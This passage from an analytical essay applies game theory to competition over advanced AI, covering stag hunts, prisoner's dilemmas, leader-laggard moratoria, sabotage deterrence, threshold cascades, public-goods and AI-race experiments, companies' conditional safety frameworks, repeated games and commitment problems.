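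Others think that speed has public benefits or makes the world safer. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that accelerating AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable. In RAND's model, this view means that c is negative, so both countries would be better off if both accelerated. Abraham and colleagues dismiss this case as implausible. It is more plausible if c is the added danger of haste minus the value of having the benefits sooner. Someone who thinks the danger is small and the benefits are large could then reasonably put c below zero.

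From outside, deadlock and a prisoner's dilemma look the same, since everyone races in both. But players in a prisoner's dilemma would accept a limit that bound all the rivals and that none could evade, while players in deadlock would refuse it. By this test, the AI company heads who called for a joint slowdown in September 2026 do not see themselves as in deadlock, although calling for a limit is much easier than accepting one.

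### Trust between states that want to survive

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the usual case for an American race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. But then China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its own survival, and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The system would also have to improve very suddenly to provide such an advantage, which would make it hardest for its makers to control. And the few people who did control it could overpower their own country's institutions as well as foreign armies.

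Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each if both sides hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table gives the 2 to the side that holds back, but that would make restraint best whatever the rival did, which contradicts their text.) A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that the other will. This is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still be enough.

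Their conclusion depends on the assumption that a state cares above all about its survival, and that being at a rival's mercy would be as bad for it as human extinction. Such a state gains nothing by dominating others if nobody threatens it. In the essay's model, its W would be zero, so any risk of catastrophe would be enough to stop it from building alone. A state that wanted supremacy for its own sake could still be in a prisoner's dilemma. The danger to domestic institutions may also deter a country's leaders less than its citizens, because the leaders might end up with the power.

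Even a purely defensive state will race if it expects its rival to. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers a Chinese success as bad as losing control, so it builds. If it put the chance of China building one below 10 per cent, it would do better to wait.

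Several writers on relations between the United States and China take a similar view. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), also call the competition a stag hunt, but they don't rely on superintelligence. They see the shared prize as partly trade and partly avoiding mistakes, such as an escalation that starts because one side overestimates the threat from the other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is also constrained, and that enforceable limits could provide this confidence without goodwill. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and call mutual restraint on the most advanced AI the rational choice for each state. That would be true in a stag hunt, provided each state expected the other's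 restraint. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, accordingly argues that outsiders could verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release such systems.

### Leaders and laggards

Rivals in these models have equal chances, but in practice one usually has a lead. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask whether a moratorium on superintelligence could serve the interests of both a leader and a laggard. A state in their model can race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which slows it down but removes that risk. A pausing state can still win, so "pause" here is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a ban. A safe win is worth 1, and everyone loses C in a catastrophe.

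The table applies their formulas to a contest in which the loser gets nothing and a lead counts for a lot.

| Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Both racing is stable if C is below | Both pausing is stable if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 95% | never | 3.9 |

Two equal rivals are in a stag hunt when C is between 1.6 and 8.9. Below that range both race, and above it each pauses whatever the other does. A leader with a 95 per cent chance of winning pauses in any case, because it can be careful and still expect to win. The laggard keeps racing unless C exceeds 3.9, since cutting corners is its only real hope of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

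An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because two countries that got powerful AI at about the same time would keep the existing balance of power. Roussel and colleagues say that the temptation to race is greatest when the rivals are evenly matched. By their formulas, both claims are partly right. Equal rivals can sustain a joint pause at a lower C than unequal ones, but they can also stay stuck in a race at a much higher C, so trust matters more when the race is close.

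Dividing the gains more equally helps here too. If second place were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, equal rivals could sustain a pause once C exceeded 0.8 instead of 1.6. If second place were worth 0.7, they could sustain one however small C was.

A country that is behind may still refuse a pause that would lock it into second place. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently second. In RAND's model, with the division of 75 and 45, a country certain to come second under the agreement would get 45, less than the 50 it could expect if both accelerated. It would therefore prefer the race, and the game would be deadlock for that country. It would accept second place only if that were worth more than 50.

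Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and that this fear would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence is open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have set up since 2023. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that any head of government considers a catastrophe so much worse than losing the race that they would stop. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

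### Sabotage as an equilibrium and as a threat

A country can also get ahead by damaging its rival's programme. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the equilibrium of a single round is mutual sabotage. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike, and each addition makes the competition more intense. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of AGI to others, or systems that pursue unintended aims.

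Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose keeping the peace through the threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect them to disable its project. The threat is meant to lower T, the payoff from accelerating alone. In RAND's example with 100 and 20, a country gains 6 by accelerating alone, so an expected loss of more than 6 from sabotage would turn the dilemma into a stag hunt.

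For the threat of sabotage to work as a deterrent, a country that holds back must be safe from it. If a country gains by sabotaging a rival even when the rival is cooperating, as in Root's single round, holding back gives no protection, so the threat gives no one a reason to do it. Rivals would also have to notice a project in time and stop it without starting a war, which is the danger that Katzke and Futerman expect from a race.

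### Companies in a crowded market

Companies have other reasons to race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. With enough competitors, the companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

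A simplified example with a fixed risk shows how that can happen. Suppose building AGI carries a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in which every company loses 200, including any that dropped out of the race. If there is no disaster, the first company to build AGI gains 100. With n equal competitors, each expects 90/n − 20 from the race, which is 25 with two companies, 2.5 with four and −11 with ten. But if one of the ten dropped out, it would expect −20, because it would give up its chance of winning and still face the risk of disaster. With four or fewer companies, the game is deadlock, because they all expect to gain from the race and would refuse a ban on AGI. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma with five or more, because all would welcome a ban but each would be tempted to break it.

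In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita similarly concludes that a company asking for industry-wide rules may be acting in its own interest, because common limits would mean it no longer had to rush to keep up with its rivals. Such calls are therefore weak evidence of public spirit, but they are some evidence that the companies feel trapped by competition.

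Competition can make companies too slow as well as too hasty. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a large advantage for the first company leads to premature releases, especially when the companies' technologies are alike. But a company may also wait for its rivals to try a risky product first and learn from their mistakes. Askell and colleagues point to research suggesting that latecomers to a market often do better than pioneers. If that were true of countries developing AI, B would exceed A in RAND's terms, and neither country would gain by accelerating.

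### Five ways to make cooperation more likely

The five factors that Askell and colleagues list can be put to work on RAND's example. They treat trust as the probability p that the other player will cooperate, and a player should cooperate if

p × R + (1 − p) × S > p × T + (1 − p) × P

The table starts from the division of 100 and 20, where T is 66, R is 60, P is 50 and S is 34. It then changes one thing at a time.

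| Factor | What changes | Example | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | p | 50% to 90% | Accelerate |
| Shared upside | R | 60 to 70 | Hold back if p is above 80% |
| Low advantage | T | 66 to 56 | Hold back if p is above 80% |
| Low exposure | S | 34 to 44 | Accelerate |
| Shared downside | P | 50 to 40 | Accelerate |

In a prisoner's dilemma, then, nothing else helps until R is larger than T. Once T has fallen to 56, for example, raising S by 10 or lowering P by 10 reduces the trust needed from 80 to 60 per cent. Doing both makes holding back the best choice whatever the rival does.

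Law and markets already change these payoffs. Askell and colleagues note that fines and lawsuits make careless development less profitable, which lowers T and P, while customers who pay more for safe products raise R and S. Evidence about the danger can also change how a company or government values each outcome, and it usually affects several payoffs at once. If both countries in the example learned that c was 20 rather than 10, T, P and S would all fall by 10, and each country would hold back if it were more than 80 per cent sure that the other would too.

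A more equal division also changes both T and S. If the winner gets 75 instead of 100 and the loser gets 45 instead of 20, T falls by 10 and S rises by 10.

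## How one actor's defection leads others to defect

In most of the models so far, the players choose at the same time. But companies and governments can also watch one another, and one that meant to share may grab after it sees a rival grab. This cannot happen in a strict prisoner's dilemma, because every player already prefers to grab no matter what the others do. Defection spreads only among actors whose choice depends on how many others are still sharing.

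### Thresholds

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) opens with ice-hockey players, most of whom played without helmets even after a stick injured a well-known player's brain. One player admitted this was foolish but wore no helmet because the others didn't. Schelling asked how small a group can be and still gain from restraint while everyone else does as they like. He called this minimum size k.

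In the earlier example with six players, everyone gets 25 if all of them grab. A player who shares gets 40 if one other grabs, 30 if two do and 20 if three do. Sharing therefore beats a general scramble only if at least four players share, so k is 4. Players who had agreed to share as long as it left them better off than a general scramble would tolerate two defectors but stop sharing if there were a third. If k were 6, a single defector would end the agreement.

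Schelling's players are all alike, but those in Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) have different thresholds. A person's threshold is the number of others who must do something before that person will do it too. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover strikes, migration, new technologies and any other choice whose costs and benefits depend on how many people have already made it.

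Suppose ten AI developers each have a different threshold, from 0 to 9, for how many others must grab before they do. The developer with a threshold of 0 grabs first. That leads the developer with a threshold of 1 to grab, those two lead the next to grab, and so on until all ten have. If the second developer's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first would still grab, but no one else would, because each of the others would need to see at least two defectors first.

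| Thresholds of the ten | Average | Number who grab |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 ... 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 ... 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 1 for all ten | 1 | 0 |

The developers in the last row are much more willing to grab than those in the first, but none of them does because none will go first. Granovetter concluded that inferring people's dispositions from what their group ends up doing is risky. A newspaper would probably call the first industry reckless and the second responsible, though the only difference is that one company in the second is slightly more patient.

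The same sensitivity appears in larger groups. Each actor grabs once the share of others who have grabbed reaches their threshold, and the spread stops when no one else's threshold has been reached. Granovetter modeled a group of 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds vary, is 12, the spread stops at about 4 people, but if it is 13, everyone joins.

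A lucky gap in the thresholds gives little protection if people sometimes act out of character. In the second row of the table, one unprompted grab by any of the other nine would bring the count to two and lead all the rest to grab too. If each of the nine had a 2 per cent chance of grabbing unprompted each month, and nobody could reverse a grab, the chance of a full scramble within a year would be almost 90 per cent. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the group's outcome less sensitive to the exact thresholds, and so easier to predict.

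Nobody knows how many others would have to defect before a real AI developer did too. Counting defectors is also a simplification, because a defection by the leading laboratory would probably make the others more likely to defect than defections by several small ones would.

### Four reasons to follow a defector

One actor's defection can make sharing less worthwhile for the others. LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, model researchers who decide whether to follow an ethical code that works only if enough of them do. Suppose ten developers have 100 each, and each gives up 10 if it holds back. If fewer than six hold back, there is an even chance of an accident in which everyone loses 80. With exactly six holding back, each of them keeps 90 and the four free riders keep 100. If one of the six leaves, it can expect 60 and the remaining five can expect 50, so each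 of the five would gain 10 by leaving too. The first to leave also lowers its own expected payoff from 90 to 60, so a collapse from this point has to start with someone who misjudges the risk or the number of others holding back. LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that cooperation has the best chance when groups are small, restraint requires little sacrifice, and people think failure is likely to bring large losses.

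One country's defection is also evidence about how others will behave. In one version of RAND's race, a country should hold back only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that its rival will. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that governments are generally cautious, in which case each has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, and a 20 per cent chance that they are not, in which case each has a 30 per cent chance. It is then 78 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. If it sees a third country accelerate, it should think general caution much less likely, and its confidence in its rival falls to 52 per cent. It will now accelerate too, although neither its payoffs nor its rival's behaviour has changed. Good information about why the third country accelerated could prevent this.

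People may also follow a defector because restraint has come to feel unfair. Someone who gave up an advantage on the understanding that others would do the same may refuse to keep holding back, even if holding back would still be better for them.

Finally, an actor may do better by defecting early. If there are only a few good sites for data centres, an actor that expects three rivals to defect next month gains nothing by waiting. Defection that would have spread over ten steps can then become a rush. Actors hold back instead when they benefit from letting others go first, as can happen in Choi and colleagues' model of risky new products.

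### Experiments on conditional cooperation

Laboratory experiments can separate the sense of unfairness from other reasons for defecting. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Students could keep their tokens or put them into a common project, which paid every group member 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. If all four contributed everything, each would end with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if they all kept everything. Yet a student lost 0.6 tokens for each one contributed, whatever the others did.

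Each student filled in a table showing how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three in their group. They played only once, and one student's contribution in each group was taken from their table after the others had made theirs. That student had no reason to guess what the others would do, build a reputation or hurry, and would always have earned the most by giving nothing.

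Half of the students nevertheless gave more when the others gave more, which economists call conditional cooperation. Thirteen gave nothing, however much the others gave. Six roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then gave less and less as the others gave more, a "hump-shaped" pattern. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

The main finding has held up in later studies. Herrmann and Thöni (2009) found a similar share of conditional cooperators in Russia but a different mix of the other types. Thöni and Volk (2018) combined 17 replications in *Conditional cooperation*, and *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the proportions they found.

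| Source | People | Conditional cooperators | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues | 44 | 50% | 30% |
| Thöni and Volk | about 7,100 | 61% | 19% |

Thöni and Volk refined the definitions, so small differences between the rows mean little. Matching others' contributions also doesn't prove a sense of fairness. *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?* lists a wish to conform, a dislike of unequal results and confusion as other possible explanations. Confusion seems unlikely to explain most of the matching in Zurich, where every student had correctly answered ten questions about the rules.

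Conditional cooperators can still bring cooperation down, because most of them give a little less than the others do. Suppose three members of a group each give 90 per cent of what the other members gave on average in the previous round, and the fourth gives nothing. If the three start at 20 tokens, they each give 12 in the second round, 7.2 in the third and 2.6 in the fifth. If the fourth member behaved like the other three, all four would still give about 13 each in the fifth round. Fischbacher and colleagues use this pattern to explain why contributions decline in almost all repeated experiments of this type.

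Some groups keep cooperating. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, ran a ten-round game of the same kind with 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages, for stakes that were high relative to local incomes. Groups of five settled early into either high or low cooperation and mostly stayed there. A group was very likely to finish with high cooperation if about 60 per cent of its members gave more than average in the first few rounds. Falls from high to low cooperation were more common than recoveries, though people with more friends in the village were less likely to fall.

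Papamichalis and colleagues also estimated that when the rest of a person's group gave one unit less on average, that person gave about one unit less in the next round. A response this strong is just enough to make the effect of a single defection last. If one member of a group of five gives 4 units less for one round, the average that each of the others sees falls by 1. Each of those four then gives 1 unit less in the next round, so the group's total is still 4 units lower, and it stays that way in later rounds. If people responded half as strongly, the shortfall would halve each round and soon disappear.

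People with hump-shaped responses may slow the spread of defection. They free-ride when others are generous, but give more as others' contributions fall towards half of the maximum. In *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026) put about 10 per cent of people in this category and simulated what happens when successful strategies spread through a population. In groups of 8 to 13, where the common good required a minimum level of contributions, cooperation survived with these partial exploiters in the population and mostly collapsed without them. A comparable AI company would do little joint safety work while its rivals do a lot, do more as they cut back, and stop if they stop altogether.

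### A race in the laboratory

Unlike public-goods games, the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* had a winner. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

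A player who won or tied after making unsafe moves risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the player's moves that had been unsafe, reaching 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, if every move had been unsafe. A player who lost faced no setback.

A single round is a deadlock, as noted earlier. Over a race of average length, two players who are always safe each get 59, which is half the prize plus 1 for each of nine rounds. Two who are always unsafe each get 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback.

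| Maximum risk | T (unsafe alone) | R (both safe) | P (both unsafe) | S (safe alone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the whole race is a deadlock too. At the two higher levels, both players do better if both are safe than if both take risks, so the race is a dilemma in the broad sense. But if players can only choose to be always safe or always unsafe, the game at those levels is a stag hunt. It would be a strict prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk were between about 13 and 51 per cent, and no group faced a risk in that range.

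The results did not support the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They had expected safer play at 90 per cent than at 60, but players chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time in both groups. Under the payoffs in the table, a player at 60 per cent should always choose safety only if about 68 per cent sure that the other player will too, while at 90 per cent being 3 per cent sure is enough. Players either did not work this out or cared about something else, such as winning. Their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices either.

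The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing the first results. Its players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time. The difference from the other groups is barely significant in a simple comparison, and not significant once the analysis adjusts for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. In the 10 per cent group, 69 per cent of the players were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group.

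An exploratory analysis, which looked for patterns nobody had predicted, covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people from the second round onwards. Players who had just played safe were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just chosen it. The coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 65 per cent. In the type of model that the researchers had registered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the coefficient is only 0.28 and narrowly misses significance. Some of the apparent tendency to follow a rival may therefore come from differences between pairs.

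The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant when the analysis includes the player's opening move, and not significant when it doesn't. For a player who had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, the estimated odds of another unsafe choice fell slightly with each step behind.

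Players may also have chosen unsafe development because of the game's rules rather than out of fear. Only a winner or a player who tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could choose unsafe development for its higher payoff at no risk. The experiment tested only private risks of this kind. An AI developer that had fallen behind might reason the same way about bankruptcy or a lawsuit, but not about a catastrophe that would harm everyone.

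Small defections were especially profitable. Against a rival who always played safe, a player could make one unsafe move at the start, play safe from then on and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that one move carries a 10 per cent chance of a setback but gives an average payoff of about 99, compared with 59 for staying safe. If rivals copy each other's last move, however, the other player repeats the unsafe move, and the first player then copies it in turn.

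The game is based on an earlier model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which careful developers may abandon safety to avoid falling further behind. When the final prize is much larger than the profits along the way and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the model produces a dilemma only if the risk of a setback is between 33 and 78 per cent. At lower risks everyone does better by hurrying, and at higher risks careful developers do well enough that others imitate them. Readiness to retaliate does not change these limits, because a short race ends before retaliation can have much effect.

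### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Several AI companies' own rules allow them to relax their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

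Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar provision in a footnote. If a rival had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would add little to the risk. It promised that it would then acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its recommended safeguards would protect society only if other relevant organisations adopted similar ones.

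In Granovetter's terms, the OpenAI and Anthropic provisions have a threshold of 1. If many companies had such clauses, one careless developer could free them all from their commitments. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the developer it follows would weaken the effect, much as a half-strength response would in the Honduran groups. Conditional commitments can also support cooperation, as when a pledge takes effect only if others sign it.

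The argument that one more company adds little to the risk is sound for some dangers. If a rival's chatbot already gives out instructions for making a weapon, a second chatbot that does so makes them only a little easier to get. But the argument fails when each system adds a separate risk. If every unsafe system independently had a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one would escape would be 10 per cent with one system, 19 per cent with two and 41 per cent with five.

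These clauses show that companies expected they might want to follow a rival, but not that any did. Anthropic's later revision, in February 2026, comes closer to an example of a company doing so. Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and dropped an earlier commitment to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that commitments by one company made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead.

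A stated reason of this kind is evidence, but a company that wants to relax its rules for profit also has a motive to blame its rivals. Companies that change their rules at about the same time may also be reacting to the same event, such as a technical advance or a change of government, rather than to each other. Papamichalis and colleagues could separate these possibilities because they knew the order of every move and the make-up of the groups was close to random. Nobody can assign rivals to AI companies at random, but internal documents written before a rule change would help, as would a case in which a rival's move came as a surprise and only its direct competitors followed.

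### The individual scramble for capital

In 2025 and 2026, people in and around the technology industry talked, often half-jokingly, about making enough money to escape a "permanent underclass". The worry is that once AI can do most jobs, people who own capital will live well on its returns and everyone else will have no wages to save from. Rudolf Laine set out much of the reasoning at the end of 2024 in the essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. He added that governments would have less reason to look after people whose work they no longer needed.

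A widespread rise in saving need not be a cascade, even though it looks like one. A worker who expects wages to collapse should save more whether or not anyone else does, and millions of people who have read the same forecasts may reach that conclusion separately. One person's saving also has almost no effect on another's prospects, and may even help them if the money pays for new investment.

People can still influence one another. A student who sees friends leave university to start AI companies may take it as a sign that time is short. A rush to buy existing shares or houses also rewards those who buy first, because if prices double, the same savings buy half as much. To tell whether people are influencing one another or reacting separately to the same forecast, researchers would need to know whether those who saw others hurry changed their plans more than those who read the same news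 but saw no one hurry.

Saving out of one's wages could make sharing harder, even though it breaks no agreement and so is not a grab in the sense used here. People who believe they have secured their own future have less to gain from a tax or public fund that would share the proceeds of AI more widely. If enough of them withdrew their support, such a scheme would be less likely to pass, and everyone else would have more reason to look after themselves.

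## Why repeated dealings and promises may not sustain sharing

Companies and governments deal with one another repeatedly, so an actor that grabs the gains can lose the others' cooperation later. If that loss outweighs the gain, sharing can be stable even in a prisoner's dilemma. According to *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), many game theorists use this reasoning to explain why people cooperate more than the single-round game predicts.

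### A gain now against losses later

Suppose A and B divide a new pool of 100 every year, with the same payoffs as before. Both follow a rule that game theorists call grim trigger: share until someone grabs, then grab forever. Let w be the weight each puts on next year's payoff. If w is 0.9, a payoff of 100 next year counts as much as 90 now.

A player who keeps sharing gets R every year, which adds up to R/(1 − w). A player who grabs gets T once and P every year afterwards, which adds up to T + wP/(1 − w). Sharing is at least as good if

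w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T at 75, R at 50 and P at 25, the weight on future payoffs must be at least 25/50, or 0.5, for sharing to last. At a weight of 0.9, sharing for ever is worth 500 and grabbing is worth 300.

Punishment has to come quickly. If B takes two years to notice a grab, A collects 75 in both years, and the weight must be at least 0.71 for sharing to last. Abraham and colleagues stress that punishment works only if countries can detect that a rival has stopped cooperating.

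A race for advanced AI may end before next year's payoff arrives. Let h be the chance each year that someone wins outright and play ends. Next year's payoff then counts for only w(1 − h). If w is 0.9, this comes to 0.81 when h is 10 per cent, which is enough to sustain sharing, but only 0.45 when h is 50 per cent, which is too little. Sharing fails once h exceeds about 44 per cent, or about 21 per cent if a grab takes two years to notice.

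These limits are generous to sharing because they assume that grabbing does not affect who wins outright. If a lone grab also raised a player's chance of winning outright by an amount worth 25, T would be 100. The weight would then have to be at least 0.67, and sharing would fail once h passed 26 per cent.

Sharing is harder to sustain when everyone can foresee the last round than when the game merely has a high chance of ending. Suppose A and B know that they will play exactly ten times. In the tenth round, both grab because neither can punish the other later. Both know in the ninth round that sharing won't lead the other to share in the tenth, so they grab then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people often cooperate for a while in such games, as Flood and Dresher's two players did, although by this reasoning they would grab from the start.

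Even when repetition can support sharing, it does not guarantee it. A set of results known as the folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain many outcomes, including unequal divisions and permanent grabbing, so they still have to settle on one. Conitzer and Oesterheld also warn that a small change in conditions may be enough to turn full cooperation into none. They cite simulations by Moon and Conitzer of players who hear about defections through a social network. As conditions gradually changed, the group that could sustain cooperation suddenly shrank from everyone to no one.

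### A race that could end in any round

RAND's repeated version of its race combines yearly returns with a final prize. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, in which case the countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress and choose again. If AGI arrives, they get the payoffs of the single-choice game and the race ends. The interim returns are C for each country if both hold back, F for a country that accelerates alone, and D for each if both accelerate.

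In the simpler variant, each country picks one pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Holding back is then the best reply to a rival that holds back if

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

For the prisoner's dilemma in which the first country gets 100 and the second gets 20, the term in the large brackets is 16 − 10 = 6. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, C must be at least 0.67 larger than F. At 50 per cent the difference must be at least 6, and at 80 per cent at least 24. So careful development has to earn more than haste until AGI arrives, perhaps because customers trust the products more. If haste earns more then too, restraint fails however unlikely AGI is.

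Abraham and colleagues conclude that a low chance of AGI arriving makes cooperation easier. That is true in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the stag hunt a low chance makes cooperation harder. With gains of 75 and 45, the term in the brackets is −4, because fear of a badly built AGI outweighs the prize for being first. If accelerating alone earned 1 more per round in the meantime, the countries would hold back only if the chance of arrival were above 20 per cent.

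In the other variant, the countries use grim trigger. Restraint is then stable if

c + (p/(1 − p)) × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

Take gains of 100 and 20 again, with interim returns of 4 if both hold back, 5 for accelerating alone and 2 if both accelerate. Restraint could never last in the simpler variant, because F is larger than C. With grim trigger, it lasts if the chance of arrival in each round is below about 63 per cent. If the harm c were 2 instead of 10, the limit would be about 29 per cent.

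The threat is effective because a single defection starts a permanent race, and AGI will then be the dangerous kind whenever it comes. But the country that carries out the threat suffers that harm too. After a defection, both countries would do better to forgive and slow down again, and the threat does less to deter a country from cheating if it expects to be forgiven.

The model also keeps the chance of arrival the same in every round, which Abraham and colleagues note may be wrong if knowledge builds up. A rising chance could stop sharing years before it reaches the level at which sharing fails. In the example of A and B, that level is 44 per cent. If both know that h will pass it in five years and stay above it, they will both grab from then on, whatever anyone did before. The fifth year then works like a known last round, so neither has a reason to share in the year before it, and the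 same reasoning applies to each earlier year back to the present.

### The commitment problem

Repeated dealings can sustain sharing only while each side can still hurt the others. If one side is about to become much stronger, it may soon be able to break its word without fear, and the others may prefer to act before that happens. Political scientists call this a commitment problem and have used it mainly to explain wars.

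Armed rivals can nearly always both do better by settling than by fighting, as in the model of guns and butter. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives three possible reasons why they sometimes fight anyway: they misjudge each other's strength or resolve, they cannot divide what they are fighting over, or they cannot trust each other to keep the bargain. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the second reason is a case of the third. Two sides could draw lots for something they cannot divide, but the loser might not accept the result.

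A numerical example shows how a promise can fail even if both sides know everything. A and B share an income of 100 a year. Either can fight for all of it, but a fight would permanently destroy a fifth of it. Today each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so fighting is worth 40 a year to A on average. Next year, B's chance will rise to 90 per cent and stay there. B will then be able to get 72 a year on average by fighting, so it will not accept less, and A can expect at most 28.

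B can promise A 45 a year forever, which both would prefer to a fight now. But B would gain by breaking that promise next year, and A knows it. The best B can do is give A the whole 100 this year. At a weight of 0.9, waiting would then be worth 352 in total to A, less than the 400 from fighting, so A fights.

The outcome depends on the size of the shift. Powell shows that very patient players fight if D(1 − d) > d, where D is the rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the fraction that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys a fifth, they fight if the rise is more than 25 percentage points. If B's chance had risen only to 70 per cent, A could have expected 44 a year and would have waited.

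Patience makes sharing harder to sustain here, although it supports sharing in a repeated game. If A put a weight below 0.83 on next year, it would take the 100 and accept what followed.

The speed of the shift matters as well. If B's chance of winning rose by 10 points a year for four years, B could hand over the whole income each year until the shift was complete. Waiting would then be worth 528 to A, so A would not fight. Powell therefore attributes war to shifts that are both large and rapid, but Krainin (2015) shows that slow shifts can also cause war if they continue for long enough. At a weight of 0.97, for example, the four-year shift would leave A with 1,209 if it waited and 1,333 if it fought.

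### A company or state that expects a decisive lead

Advanced AI could shift power unusually far and fast. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks that a country that alone developed superintelligence would be more likely than not to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no one else could constrain it afterwards. Whether it kept its earlier promises would then depend on its goodwill. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are more doubtful that it would gain such an advantage, because it would have to make itself nearly safe from nuclear retaliation. They add that rivals may act on the fear of such an advantage even if it is technically impossible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could create uncertainty about the balance of power and make states afraid that rivals will overtake them.

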